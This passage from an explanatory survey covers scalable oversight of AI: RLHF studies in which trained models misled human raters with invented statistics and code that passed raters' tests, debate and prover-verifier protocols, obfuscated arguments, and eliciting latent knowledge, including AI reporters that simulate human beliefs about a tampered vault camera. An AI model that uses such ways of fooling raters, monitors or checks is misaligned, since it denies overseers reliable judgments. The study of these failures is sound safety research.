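Judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. A developer could keep only the confident judgments, but would lose 72% of the data. Using this rule in a different setting would also be risky, since the freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers grew more confident in its mistakes.

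### Training a model to win approval

In the experiments so far, nobody had trained the AI on the judgments of people like its evaluators. RLHF does train a model on such judgments, and it may teach the model to produce whatever raters approve of, including errors they tend to miss.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared models before and after RLHF. They hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer about a QuALITY story, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes to judge each short program. These raters lacked time more than competence, so they weren't fully lay raters, but they also had to judge answers they couldn't fully check.

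For the story questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because raters in a pilot study had usually run only two or three simple tests of their own.

| | Raters' errors, before and after training | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after |
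|---|---|---|
| Stories, specialised reward model | 43% → 59% | 41% → 65% |
| Stories, general reward model | 41% → 48% | 47% → 70% |
| Programs | 31% → 46% | 30% → 48% |

Training raised the raters' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were right. The trained models backed up wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the raters wrote. The raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's, so they hadn't become lazier.

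Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious problems in the code. During training, the software cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions couldn't be answered from the remaining text. The reward models weren't given the stories. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model had no way to check whether it did. About a third of the programming problems were also missing part of their text.

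Chandna and colleagues repeated the training set-up that combined the stories with the general reward model, but they restored the full text, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% instead of staying flat. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They didn't repeat the other two set-ups or the tests with human raters. They still think that optimising for approval can teach models to mislead people, but they doubt that the original study shows how often ordinary training does so.

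Despite these problems, Wen's team did find that human raters accepted more wrong answers from the trained models. But it is unclear whether training would produce such models under normal conditions. The reward models happened to be in much the same position as a lay rater, since they could judge only how an argument sounded. But the model being trained was also unusually ignorant. A model that knows the answer can also win approval by being right if right answers tend to sound better to the rater, though they don't to the compactness rater.

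### Asking a critic to find the flaw

Developers can use another AI model as a critic to identify a specific error, so that people don't have to judge the whole answer. In the story task, the critic could flag a quotation as invented, and the rater could check by searching the text. This works only if the critic is good at finding real errors.

*FindTheFlaws*, a 2025 collection of five datasets by Recchia, Mangat and two co-authors, tests whether a critic can find the mistake in a flawed answer. It contains long worked answers in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban. Experts have either confirmed that an answer is sound or marked where its reasoning goes wrong. Comparing a critic's objection with the experts' mark shows whether the critic found the actual mistake, since one that objects to everything will also object to every flawed answer. When the collection came out,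 experts did better than the best models on some of the datasets.

Sinha and colleagues (2025), cited by Recchia and colleagues, found that language models often failed to show what was wrong with a faulty program even when they could write a correct one. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a developer can't assume that a model that answers well is also good at finding flaws in answers.

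A critic's high score on *FindTheFlaws* wouldn't show that lay raters benefit from it, because they still have to decide whether to believe it. Suppose a critic tells the compactness rater that "compact" has a technical definition, and that even the tiny interval (0, 0.001) fails it. The rater can look up the definition and see that the word doesn't mean small. But a bad critic could attack the correct answer by objecting that nobody needs infinitely many intervals to cover something one unit long. A single interval is indeed enough, but compactness requires *every* open cover to contain a finite subcover, and the rater would have trouble seeing why this makes the objection irrelevant.

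### Correcting for what raters believe

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) suggests accepting that raters will make mistakes and interpreting their ratings based on what they believed they saw. In an early RLHF experiment, people rated videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but appeared to be grasping it, and people rated it well. A developer who knows that the raters thought they saw a grasp can infer that they want the hand to grasp the ball, and can then reward real grasping.

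The method describes each output by its features, such as whether a program works and whether it has a security hole. Let $\lambda$ list the features that the output really has, $\epsilon$ the features that the rater believes it has, and $R$ the value that the rater places on each feature. Then

$$\text{rating} = \epsilon \cdot R, \qquad \text{true value to the rater} = \lambda \cdot R$$

where the dot means multiplying each feature by its value and adding up the results. If the developer knows $\lambda$ and $\epsilon$, they can use the ratings to work out $R$ and then calculate the true value.

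In a simplified version of an example from Lang and Forré, program A works but has a security hole that the rater misses, and the rater gives it 2 points. Program B also works and has a similar hole, but the rater notices this one and gives B −3. The rater believed that A's only relevant feature was that it works, so a working program must be worth 2. B's rating then implies that a security hole is worth −5. Since A has both features, its true value to the rater is 2 − 5 = −3, and the developer can correct the rating.

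Without program B, the developer couldn't do this. A's rating would be the same whether the rater thought a security hole was worth −5, 0 or +100, because the rater didn't know that A had one. A developer who guessed wrongly might even reward security holes. In general, some ambiguity remains whenever the values in $R$ could be changed in a way that alters the true value of some output but none of the ratings. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the features the rater perceives are varied enough. The rater can therefore miss some security holes, as long as they notice others and the developer knows which ones they missed.

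That last condition is hard to meet. In the compactness case, the rater values correct answers and believes that "yes" is correct. A developer who knows this, and also knows that "yes" is wrong, can reverse the rating. But that developer already has the answer and doesn't need the rater. The method is more useful when the developer knows the facts and wants to learn how much the rater cares about them, such as how bad the rater considers a security hole compared with a program that doesn't run.

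Nobody can list all of a rater's beliefs exactly, so Lang and Forré propose using the internal representations of a large AI model instead. These representations needn't match the rater's concepts one for one, as long as combinations of them can reproduce those concepts and the rater's beliefs about each output. The proposal is theoretical and untested on real raters. The developer would also have to rely on the model to represent whether an answer is correct. If the model shared the rater's misconception about compactness, the corrected rating would still favour "yes".

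## Building hard verdicts from judgments people can make

A developer who can't correct a rater's verdicts can try asking only for verdicts the rater can give. The rater who can't tell whether (0,1) is compact can still tell whether 1/2000 is bigger than 1/1000. If the answers to enough easy questions like this one settle the hard question, the rater may not need to understand it.

Computer scientists who study this idea imagine a long procedure, *M*, that puts questions to a person, *H*, and combines the answers into a verdict. They call H a *human oracle*. In computer science, an oracle is a black box, so M gets H's answers but has no access to how H reached them.

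M usually takes far too long to run. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the example of an AI that writes a long legal contract. M would ask H about every passage, which is too much work for a single training label. Researchers therefore look for ways to learn what M would conclude while asking H only a few of M's questions.

As Zhang, Foster and Sedoc note in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, this theory treats the human answers as defining what is correct. If H says a clause is fair, the theory counts it as fair, and the correct verdict on the contract is whatever M concludes from H's answers. This applies verdict as definition to the small questions instead of the final answer. In this field's theorems, "the correct answer" means M's answer, which may be a bad one if M or H is bad.

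### Checking one page of eight

Suppose M counts the late payments in eight pages of a company's accounts by asking H about each page and adding up the answers. The total is two, because pages 2 and 7 each contain one late payment.

Theorists usually call the two AI systems in a debate Alice and Bob. Alice claims that there are three late payments, and must then say how many are in the first four pages and how many are in the last four. These two numbers have to add up to three, so if the total is wrong, at least one of them is wrong too. Bob picks one to dispute, Alice splits the count for those pages in the same way, and they repeat this until they disagree about a single page.

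| Pages | Alice's count | H's count | Does Bob dispute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| 1–4 | 1 | 1 | No |
| 5–8 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| 5–6 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 7–8 | 1 | 1 | No |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | No |

The judge reads page 5, finds no late payment and rules against Alice. If Alice had given the right total, she could have divided it correctly every time, and Bob would have had no false claim to dispute. The debate takes ten divisions with 1,024 pages and about twenty with a million, but the judge still reads only one page.

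The same approach works for compactness. Alice says that (0,1) isn't compact, so the rules require her to name an open cover with no finite subcover. Alice names the intervals (1/2, 1), (1/3, 1), (1/4, 1) and so on. Bob replies that the intervals up to (1/1000, 1) are enough. Alice names a number they miss, 1/2000. Bob must now say which of the chosen intervals contains 1/2000, and the best candidate is (1/1000, 1). The judge only has to decide whether 1/2000 is bigger than 1/1000.

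A rater who knows no topology could judge this debate correctly, because the rules contain the definition of compactness. But somebody who knew the definition had to write those rules. If the author had thought "compact" meant small, the debate would have ended with an equally easy question, such as whether the interval is less than two units long, and every rater would have reached the wrong answer.

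### How far debate can reach

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems and asked which questions it could settle in principle. In place of a human judge, they considered any computer program that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Computer scientists use this as a rough definition of "fast".

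On its own, such a judge can answer only questions that are easy to work out. With one AI offering an answer, it can also settle questions whose answers are easy to check, such as what the factors of a large number are. With two AIs taking turns, it can settle questions of the form

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots)$$

In words, Alice can make an opening statement $x_0$ such that, whatever Bob replies ($x_1$), she has a further reply ($x_2$), and so on, until the judge $H$ looks at the question $q$ and the whole exchange and rules for Alice. The compactness debate has this form.

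Irving and colleagues showed that if the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, perfect debaters and a fast judge can settle every problem in the class *PSPACE*. These are the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. One of them is counting the prime numbers with up to 100 binary digits. There are about 10³⁰ numbers to check, but a debate halves the range each round, so after 100 rounds the judge only has to test whether one number is prime. Another is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a version of Go with limited turns. The debaters play a game, and the judge checks that they followed the rules and counts the score.

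Irving and colleagues call these results analogies, since nobody expects a trained model to solve every problem in PSPACE. They also say debate's usefulness depends on a claim the theorem doesn't establish, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

An example in "AI Safety via Debate" shows how much the verdict depends on the debaters' skill. Someone asks where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge would choose Bali after the second statement, Alaska after the third, and Bali again after the fourth. The judge should therefore wait until one debater gives up, and the verdict is reliable only if that debater hasn't missed a good reply.

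Later work showed that the judge needn't read the whole debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that, for any problem that debate can settle, the number of places in the transcript the judge must check grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, so doubling the length adds a fixed number of places.

The 2018 theorem also allowed the debaters unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debates in which the debaters' work is proportional to the length of M. If H always answers a given question the same way, the number of questions H must answer stays fixed however long M is.

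Real people don't always give the same answer to the same question, so the number of questions depends on how sensitive M is to their answers. Let $K$ be the most that M's chance of saying yes can change, in percentage points, when the chances of H's answers change by one point. The number of questions grows with $K^2$. A fixed number of questions can still be large. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) sets out a version of the protocol in which settling one dispute with $K = 1$ takes about 20 million samples of H's judgment. The formula comes from a proof, which doesn't have to use the smallest number that would work, but nobody could run a debate that needs this many samples with human judges.

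### Why one AI wasn't enough

Debate assumes that at least one of the two AIs argues for the truth. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) objects that supervision matters most when we don't know whether we can trust any AI. Chen and colleagues add that the debaters need similar abilities, because a much weaker honest debater may not spot its opponent's lie.

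For ordinary computations, a second AI isn't necessary. A 1992 theorem says that a single untrusted *prover* can convince a fast verifier of the correct answer to any problem in PSPACE, and will almost certainly fail to convince it of a wrong one. The verifier turns the computation into algebra and asks the prover about randomly chosen values. This requires an exact mathematical description of the computation, which M lacks because nobody can write H as a formula. Debate doesn't need such a description, because the judge can ask H when Alice and Bob disagree about what H would say.

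Other researchers have proved that no single-prover method can work for every M that consults an oracle. Suppose M reads 1,024 pages and reports whether the number of late payments is odd or even. A prover can change the result by lying about one page. A verifier who asks H about 100 random pages will miss that page about 90% of the time, and without Bob to point it out, the verifier has no better way to find it.

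Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that M is *robust*, meaning its output stays the same if up to a fraction ε of H's answers change. If 650 of 1,000 answers are yes and M reports the majority, at least 150 answers would have to change to produce even a tie.

One of their protocols works as follows. The prover runs M and records every question and answer. It then sends the verifier a cryptographic fingerprint of the record, which makes later changes detectable, and proves that M would reach the claimed result from the recorded answers. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random and puts those questions to H. Because M is robust, a false result requires more than a fraction ε of the entries to be wrong. If ε is 1%, the verifier asks 200 questions, and the chance that they all miss the wrong entries is at most

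$$(1 - 0.01)^{200} \approx 13\%$$

With 600 questions it falls to about 0.2%. These numbers are the same whether M asks a thousand questions or a billion.

Chen and colleagues also have a protocol that asks the oracle only one question and doesn't require M to be robust. It assumes instead that a low-degree polynomial gives the oracle's answers. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points, so checking one random point is enough to expose a false record. This assumption might suit a database, which researchers can rewrite as a polynomial, but there is no reason to think it holds for a person's answers.

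### Rewinding the prover

The fingerprint in Chen and colleagues' protocol is only as secure as the cryptography behind it, and AI systems are getting better at attacking cryptography. Guan and colleagues cite recent AI-discovered results against the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are, and a faster attack on elliptic-curve encryption that depends on those results. Chen and colleagues have versions that don't need cryptography, but these require more work from the verifier.

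Guan and colleagues replace the fingerprint with a snapshot of the prover, which only works because the prover is software. The verifier saves the snapshot just after the prover has completed its record, asks for one entry, restores the snapshot and asks for another. The second answer can't depend on the first question, so a dishonest prover can't invent each entry to fit the ones it has already given, and can do no better than if it had fixed the whole record in advance. The guarantee fails if the prover can store anything outside the part that the verifier rewinds, such as in a file on another machine. It also requires M to be robust.

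The researchers tested the protocol on pictures of handwritten digits. The oracle was a small program that guesses a digit from six pixels and is right 59.4% of the time, and M took a majority vote over many guesses. The verifier consulted the oracle only about 76 times, whether M consulted it 256 times or 67 million times. For the largest versions of M, the prover took about 60 times as long as running M directly. The experiment shows that the protocol works on a computer, but it doesn't show much about supervising AI. The researchers point out that for a simple majority vote, the verifier could have managed without a prover by sampling about as many guesses itself. They also chose pictures for which the vote was robust.

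Chen and colleagues think redundancy could make many real tasks robust, for instance if several people answer each question and the majority decides. That is plausible for a task that averages many opinions. Their contract example is harder, because one terrible clause can ruin a contract. If M rejects a contract whenever H objects to any clause, then a lie about one clause changes the verdict no matter how many people answer each question, and Bob would point to that clause in a debate.

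### Flaws that nobody can find

Bob can only point to a flaw after finding it. Finding it is easy in the accounts example, because Bob can read all the pages and knows which of Alice's numbers is wrong. But a dishonest debater can sometimes make an argument whose flaw is extremely hard to find. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

For example, quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding any of its factors. Suppose Alice claims that a 2,048-bit number is prime because nothing from 2 up to its square root divides it. Bob runs a quick test and knows that this is false. Alice then divides the range in two and claims that neither half contains a factor. One of these claims is false, but Bob doesn't know which, and if he disputes the true one, he will lose. Alice can keep halving the disputed range, so Bob would have to guess correctly about a thousand times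 in a row to win.

In this case Bob could win by showing the judge the quick test. In a long argument about economics or the safety of a drug, there may be no such test. The judge can't distrust every long argument in which Bob fails to find a flaw, because he wouldn't find one in a sound argument either. Guan and colleagues cite a 2025 protocol by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras that is meant to avoid this problem by having one debater estimate how likely the steps are to be true, instead of picking out a false one.

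### When H is wrong

So far we have defined H's answers as correct. This is convenient for proving theorems, but the developer of a medical chatbot doesn't want a dose to count as safe just because H says so. Once we allow that H can be wrong, H's answers are only evidence of what is correct.

If H makes random errors, such as misreading a page now and then, M can correct for them by asking the same question several times and taking the majority answer. Repetition doesn't fix systematic errors, so M has to get around them by asking different questions. UK AISI considers this a lot to expect of M and suggests a weaker assumption, that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which ones.

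It proposes a rule for debates under this assumption. Before the debate, Bob chooses a set of questions, at most a fraction ε of the total, and he may overwrite H's answer to any of them. Alice then wins only if her argument would hold no matter which of H's answers are wrong, as long as not too many are.

Suppose 30 of 1,000 pages record a late payment and ε is 1%, so Bob can overwrite ten answers. Alice can show that there are at least 20 late payments. She can't show that there are at least 25, even though it's true, because Bob will erase ten. She also can't show that the accounts contain a bribe if only one page mentions it. The rule protects the judge from being misled by a few bad answers, but it also prevents anyone from establishing a conclusion that depends on a few answers.

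A reader of UK AISI's post gave a more extreme example. Suppose H could say whether any computer program will ever stop running, and the debate is about one particular program. The questions relevant to this program are a tiny share of those about all possible programs, so Bob can probably overwrite every one of them. Alice then can't win unless she can prove the answer without H.

Another difficulty is that the fraction ε depends on which questions are counted. People may be wrong about one in a thousand of the questions they normally meet, but debaters trained to win ask different ones. If a rater is reliable except when a familiar word has a technical meaning, a dishonest debater could learn to steer every argument towards a question about whether some set is "open" or "compact". The rater's error rate on ordinary questions would still be one in a thousand, but in debates it could be close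 to 100%.

A developer can watch trained debaters to see which questions the debates produce, and could measure ε on those questions. The developer would have to repeat the measurement whenever further training changed the debaters' habits, and somebody would have to know the right answers. A reader of the post raised this last problem, and someone proposed in reply that teams with more expertise and time answer some of the same questions, which would help where such teams do better. Another suggestion is to raise ε until the debates stop being useful and then lower it slightly. This would set ε by how much protection is possible while the debates remain useful, rather than by how often people are wrong.

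Bob's set of questions is also far too large to write down. UK AISI's solution is to save a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate and ask Cliff about each question separately. The judge can try random questions to estimate how often Cliff would overwrite an answer. But Cliff would have to work out which of H's mistakes will matter without knowing where the debate will go.

### True statements that mislead

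A debate can also mislead a rater when every statement in it is true and the verdict is correct. Suppose a rater is judging whether an AI recommended the right dose of a painkiller. Many studies could each settle the question, but the winning debater cites only those that favor one company's brand. The rater approves the correct dose but also comes to believe that other brands are worse.

Holland and colleagues study this in a mathematical model of debate. The judge accepts a debater's reports as long as they are close enough to accurate, so a debater can shade each report slightly in a chosen direction without losing. They show that even when shading each report has very little effect, the total effect can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. As a partial remedy, the opposing debater looks for deviations that persist over many rounds, because honest errors should tend to cancel out.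 This catches steady shading of numbers, but it would be harder to apply to the choice of studies, because a single choice has no accurate value to deviate from.

A lay rater is more exposed to this than an expert because the rater has little idea what the debaters left out. It probably matters less when the rating is used only as a training label and nobody acts on the rater's other beliefs, but a great deal if the same person later judges related questions.

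### A checker who makes mistakes

In Zhang, Foster and Sedoc's model, by contrast, a claim's truth depends on the facts, and the human checks it, possibly badly. In their example, a conference organiser asks an AI for a schedule without conflicts. The schedule must meet a list of requirements, such as that no speaker is in two rooms at once. The organiser repeatedly picks a requirement at random and compares the relevant entries with the records.

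Suppose the schedule breaks one of 20 requirements, and the organiser checks requirements at random, possibly picking the same one more than once. Each check has a 1 in 20 chance of finding the conflict, so the chance that $n$ checks all miss it is $(19/20)^n$, which falls below 5% after 59 checks. Going through the list once takes 20 checks and is certain to find the conflict. Random checking does no better on longer lists, because it still takes about three checks per requirement to have a 95% chance of finding the conflict.

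If the organiser carries out each check correctly only 90% of the time, the chance of catching the conflict falls to 4.5% per check, and the number of checks needed rises to 66. Each extra check is also another chance to reject a good schedule by mistake. If every error by the organiser looked like a conflict, a schedule with no conflicts would pass all 66 checks only about 0.1% of the time. In Zhang and colleagues' own calculation, with 100 requirements and the same reliability, the organiser needs 332 checks.

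So the checks have to expose errors more often. Zhang and colleagues' example of a good check is a test for multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. An AI claims that multiplying tables A and B gives table C. The checker tosses a coin for each column of C to decide whether to include it, adds up the included columns, and compares the total with the one that A and B imply, which is much quicker to calculate than all of C. If C has a single wrong entry, the totals differ whenever its column is included, which is half the time. Any wrong C fails at least half the time, wherever the errors are, so five checks miss it at most 1 time in 32, or about 3%.

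This works because an error in one entry affects half of all the possible checks, whereas a conflict in a schedule affects only one. A second AI could have a similar effect if it knew about the conflict, because it could show the organiser where to look, and one careful check would then be enough.

Zhang and colleagues haven't tested their model on people. They ran conversations in which one AI model questioned another about its answer, but without the checks that their guarantees require. On GPQA, the specialists' multiple-choice questions, a smaller Claude model accepted 15% of a larger one's wrong initial answers and 67% of its right ones. On the harder Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 32% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones. Some of those "wrong" answers were probably right, because the exam's answer key contains errors, but the questioning seems to have done little good when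 the questioner couldn't check the replies.

### When the parts are sound and the whole isn't

All these methods need an M. The verifier in Chen and colleagues' work can't run M but has a description of it. They leave as an open problem how to check work on tasks that nobody can describe in this way.

Many important tasks may be what *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving) calls *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, which have no clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Some fuzzy tasks are easy. Most people can tell whether a photo contains a bus, though they would struggle to define one. Judging how well an experiment on a small AI model predicts the behavior of a more powerful one is much harder, and experts disagree about such questions.

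Breaking a fuzzy task into parts usually produces parts that are also fuzzy. To decide whether a new AI system is safe, for example, someone has to judge how relevant each experiment is. Bowkis and colleagues still think decomposition is worthwhile if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but it is an open question whether the parts are easier to judge in the tasks they care about.

Even if people judge every part correctly, they may combine the parts wrongly. In the accounts example, people combine the parts by adding them, so correct counts for the pages guarantee a correct total. Evidence about safety can't simply be added up. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each support the conclusion that a new AI system isn't *scheming* (covertly pursuing a goal of its own), but that all assume the same theory of how AI systems work.

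Suppose a reviewer starts out thinking that scheming is as likely as not, and that each paper's result is twice as likely if the system isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming double ten times, to 1,024 to 1, and the remaining risk is about 0.1%. Now suppose that, even after reading them, the reviewer should give the shared theory a 10% chance of being wrong, and that the papers are worthless if it is. The risk is then

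$$0.9 \times 0.1\% + 0.1 \times 50\% \approx 5\%$$

This is about fifty times as high, although none of the ten papers contains a mistake, so a judge who checked them one at a time would approve them all.

A debater who noticed the shared assumption could point it out, but the dependence may be harder to see than that. Bowkis and colleagues note that a group of papers can be dependent even when every pair of them is independent. Papers written by copies of the same AI model are also likely to share blind spots. Existing methods, including debate, have no good procedure for combining such evidence. A reviewer could reduce the problem by relying on only a few key papers, but if an AI chose them, the reviewer would have to trust its judgment about which papers matter.

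## Whose concept applies when AI knows more than any expert

A reviewer who lets an AI choose which papers matter relies on knowledge that the reviewer, and perhaps every other person, lacks. The compactness rater could borrow the meaning of "compact" from mathematicians and ask one of them to judge. If an AI understands a subject better than every specialist, nobody can judge for the rater, and it may be unclear who decides what the subject's terms mean.

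People can still have a standard of correctness when experts can't judge an AI's answers. On Putnam's account, "gold" applied to a particular metal long before anyone could test for it reliably, so an AI that detects gold better than any chemist is applying a standard people already have. Cases are harder when the AI doesn't sort the world into categories such as gold, diamonds and trees.

### The diamond in the vault

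In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of it, the predictor, predicts what the camera will show next from the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. The AI then searches for actions that lead to footage people like.

Many of these action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still look perfect. The predictor probably couldn't forecast that footage accurately unless its calculations somehow reflected the tampering, so it "knows" what happened in this thin sense. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) is the problem of training an AI to report such facts when people can't see them.

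The natural approach is to add a *reporter*, an extra network component that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Developers would train it on cases simple enough for people to label confidently and hope it also answers truthfully in cases people can't follow.

Christiano and colleagues point out that this training could produce either of two reporters. A *direct translator* translates what the predictor has inferred into human terms. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage and gives that as its answer. If a thief leaves a convincing fake, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes".

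The two reporters give the same answer and earn the same score on every training case where the label is right. If 10 labels in 1,000 are wrong because the tampering fooled the labeller, the translator scores 99% and an accurate simulator scores 100%. Careful labelling can therefore at best remove the simulator's advantage and leave the two tied.

### Can better training break the tie?

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that the problem remains even if the feedback contains no errors. They call an answer honest if it is the one the AI considers most probable, so an honest answer can be false. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. If the training method does not favour any of the systems that perform equally well in training, it may produce one that predicts the evaluator's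 verdicts instead of an honest one. If the evaluator does make mistakes in training, and a system can learn to predict them, every system that maximises the training reward is dishonest.

The result for perfect feedback is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows that dishonesty is possible, not that it is likely, and real training methods are more likely to produce some kinds of network than others. The result also covers only methods that judge a system by its behaviour, so it might not apply to a method that examines the network's internal calculations.

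Christiano and colleagues consider many ways to favour the translator, and look for a case where each would fail. One way is to have a person secretly tamper with the vault and then label the footage, knowing what really happened. A reporter that copies an ordinary viewer would get these cases wrong, but one that reasons as well as any human could, checking for every camera weakness people know about, would get them right. That reporter would still miss tampering that exploits physics no human understands.

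AI assistants could teach people the physics. But training a network to make predictions may take much less computing than producing science that people can follow, in which case the predictor would still know more than people do. People could instead adopt whatever model of the world predicts best. That model might contain nothing recognisable as a diamond, so people would have no way to label its predictions, even if they were excellent.

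Another proposal is to reward reporters for using calculations from early in the predictor's work. The predictor presumably calculates whether someone steals the diamond before it calculates what the camera shows, so a truthful reporter could rely on earlier calculations than one that describes what the camera shows. This can fail if a thief disables the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody can find out. The predictor then calculates that nobody will notice a theft before it calculates that the diamond is gone, and a reporter that uses the earlier result could say the diamond is safe.

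These counterexamples show that the proposals aren't guaranteed to work. They don't show that the proposals would usually fail, because Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe one possible case that defeats it. In 2021 they were optimistic about making significant progress within a year. Five years later, Friedl and colleagues defined the problem more precisely but offered no solution.

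### Two models of the same world

Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and the humans describe the world with the same variables. Some notation shows what happens without that assumption.

A person's model of the world includes a set $S$ of possible histories, the probability $P$ of each, a set $\Omega$ of possible observations such as videos, and a rule $O$ that gives the video each history would produce. The AI has its own histories $S'$, probabilities $P'$ and rule $O'$, but it shares $\Omega$ with the person because both watch the same camera. Their histories may be very different, since the person's might be about robbers and diamonds while the AI's are about the positions of atoms.

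When a person sees a video $\omega$ and considers a question $q$, they work out which histories are probable given the video and read off the answer:

$$\text{HumanAnswer}(q, \omega) = \text{Answer}\big(q,\; P(s \mid O(s) = \omega)\big)$$

A translator would start from the AI's histories and use a map $c$ to convert them into the person's:

$$\text{IntendedAnswer}(q, \omega) = \text{Answer}\big(q,\; c\,(P'(s' \mid O'(s') = \omega))\big)$$

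Suppose a person thinks there is a 95% chance that the diamond stays and appears on camera, a 4.9% chance that the camera shows a theft, and a 0.1% chance of a theft hidden by perfect tampering. After seeing a diamond in the video, they should be 0.95/0.951, or about 99.9%, confident that it is there. The video also contains a slight flicker, which is noise in the person's model but almost always means tampering in the AI's model. The AI therefore concludes from the same video that there is a 2% chance the diamond is there.

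For this question, $c$ may be simple, because the AI can check whether the diamond's atoms have coordinates inside the vault. For other questions, $c$ could be enormous. The human simulator needs only the person's own model and the video, not $c$. So if training favours simpler reporters, it may wrongly favour the human simulator.

### How many trees are in the garden?

Suppose an AI's model of a garden tracks cells, water and sugar, but contains nothing corresponding to "tree". To say how many trees there are, a reporter could count woody trunks or separate root systems. A human simulator would give the number that a person watching the video would give.

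| Garden | Trunks | Root systems | What a viewer would say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate oaks | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Three oaks, and a painted screen showing four more | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| An aspen grove with 40 trunks on one root system | 40 | 1 | 40 |

Testing these reporters on a thousand gardens of separate oaks couldn't distinguish them. The painted screen exposes the simulator because the garden has only three trees, whatever the camera shows, and everyone who inspected it would agree. Inspection wouldn't settle the count in the aspen grove, because aspens send up new trunks from their roots, so a whole grove can be a single organism. Counting trunks gives 40 and counting root systems gives 1, and neither method gets any fact about the garden wrong. An AI could therefore know where every cell is and still not know which answer to give.

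One view is that the human concept already settles such cases, even if no one can say how. This view works well for "diamond", because diamonds, like gold, have an underlying nature that even a perfect-looking fake lacks. It works less well for "tree". Botanists use the word for a form of growth that evolved many times in unrelated plants, so trees have no underlying nature for the AI to discover.

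The concept seems more likely to settle some cases and leave others open. Christiano and colleagues limit their problem to straightforward questions where a wrong answer is clearly wrong, such as whether the diamond is in the room after someone has carried it away. On other questions, an AI could answer "unclear" and avoid plans that lead to unclear cases. It wouldn't have to decide whether a diamond survives being taken apart and rebuilt atom by atom if it could find a plan that leaves the diamond alone.

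But to know which cases are unclear, the AI has to know what people care about. If a machine turned a diamond into its mirror image, the owner would probably not mind. If a robotic surgeon did the same to every molecule in a dog, the organs might work and the dog might look healthy, but it would starve because it couldn't digest ordinary food. An owner who had never heard of mirror-image molecules wouldn't have thought to rule this out. The AI can't learn from the geometry alone that the same change is harmless in one case and fatal in the other.

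This makes it hard to believe that a method could safely extend human concepts from a few easy examples. Suppose a method learns from the cases people can judge, never gives a wrong "yes", and always settles at least one new case. Developers could add its answers to the training data and run it again. If they repeated this until every case was settled, the method would have learned how to treat the mirror-image dog from data that contained nothing about what people value. Alternatively, the process might add trivial cases forever and never settle the case of the dog. No method is perfect in practice, and one with a 99.9% chance of avoiding errors in each round would have only a 37% chance of avoiding them for 1,000 rounds.

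### What people would say after ideal reflection

Perhaps the open cases depend on what people would conclude if they had all the relevant facts, unlimited time and nobody manipulating them. Someone who learned about the aspens' roots would ask why they wanted the number. They would need to count 40 if they were buying a guard for each trunk, but 1 if they were estimating how many genetically distinct plants a disease could kill. If the dog's owner understood its molecules, they would surely say that the surgery had failed.

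Using reflection as the standard for every question gets some cases backwards. People reflecting on the vault should conclude that the diamond is gone because it is gone. If the thief destroyed all the evidence, they might reflect forever without finding out, but the diamond would still be missing. Reflection is a better standard for cases like the aspen grove, where people know the facts and have to decide how their concept applies.

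Even then, it may not lead to a single answer. In Jackman's example, whether Edwin applied "ave" to planes depended on whether he first saw one in the air or on the ground. People who learned the same facts about aspens in a different order might also apply "tree" differently, and "ideal" doesn't specify which order is right.

Nobody can carry out ideal reflection, so an AI would have to predict its result. To do this, it would have to simulate people who know much more than the raters do, and supply the knowledge those simulated people have. If it leaves out of that knowledge the fact that the camera was tampered with, its prediction will be as wrong as the ordinary human simulator's.

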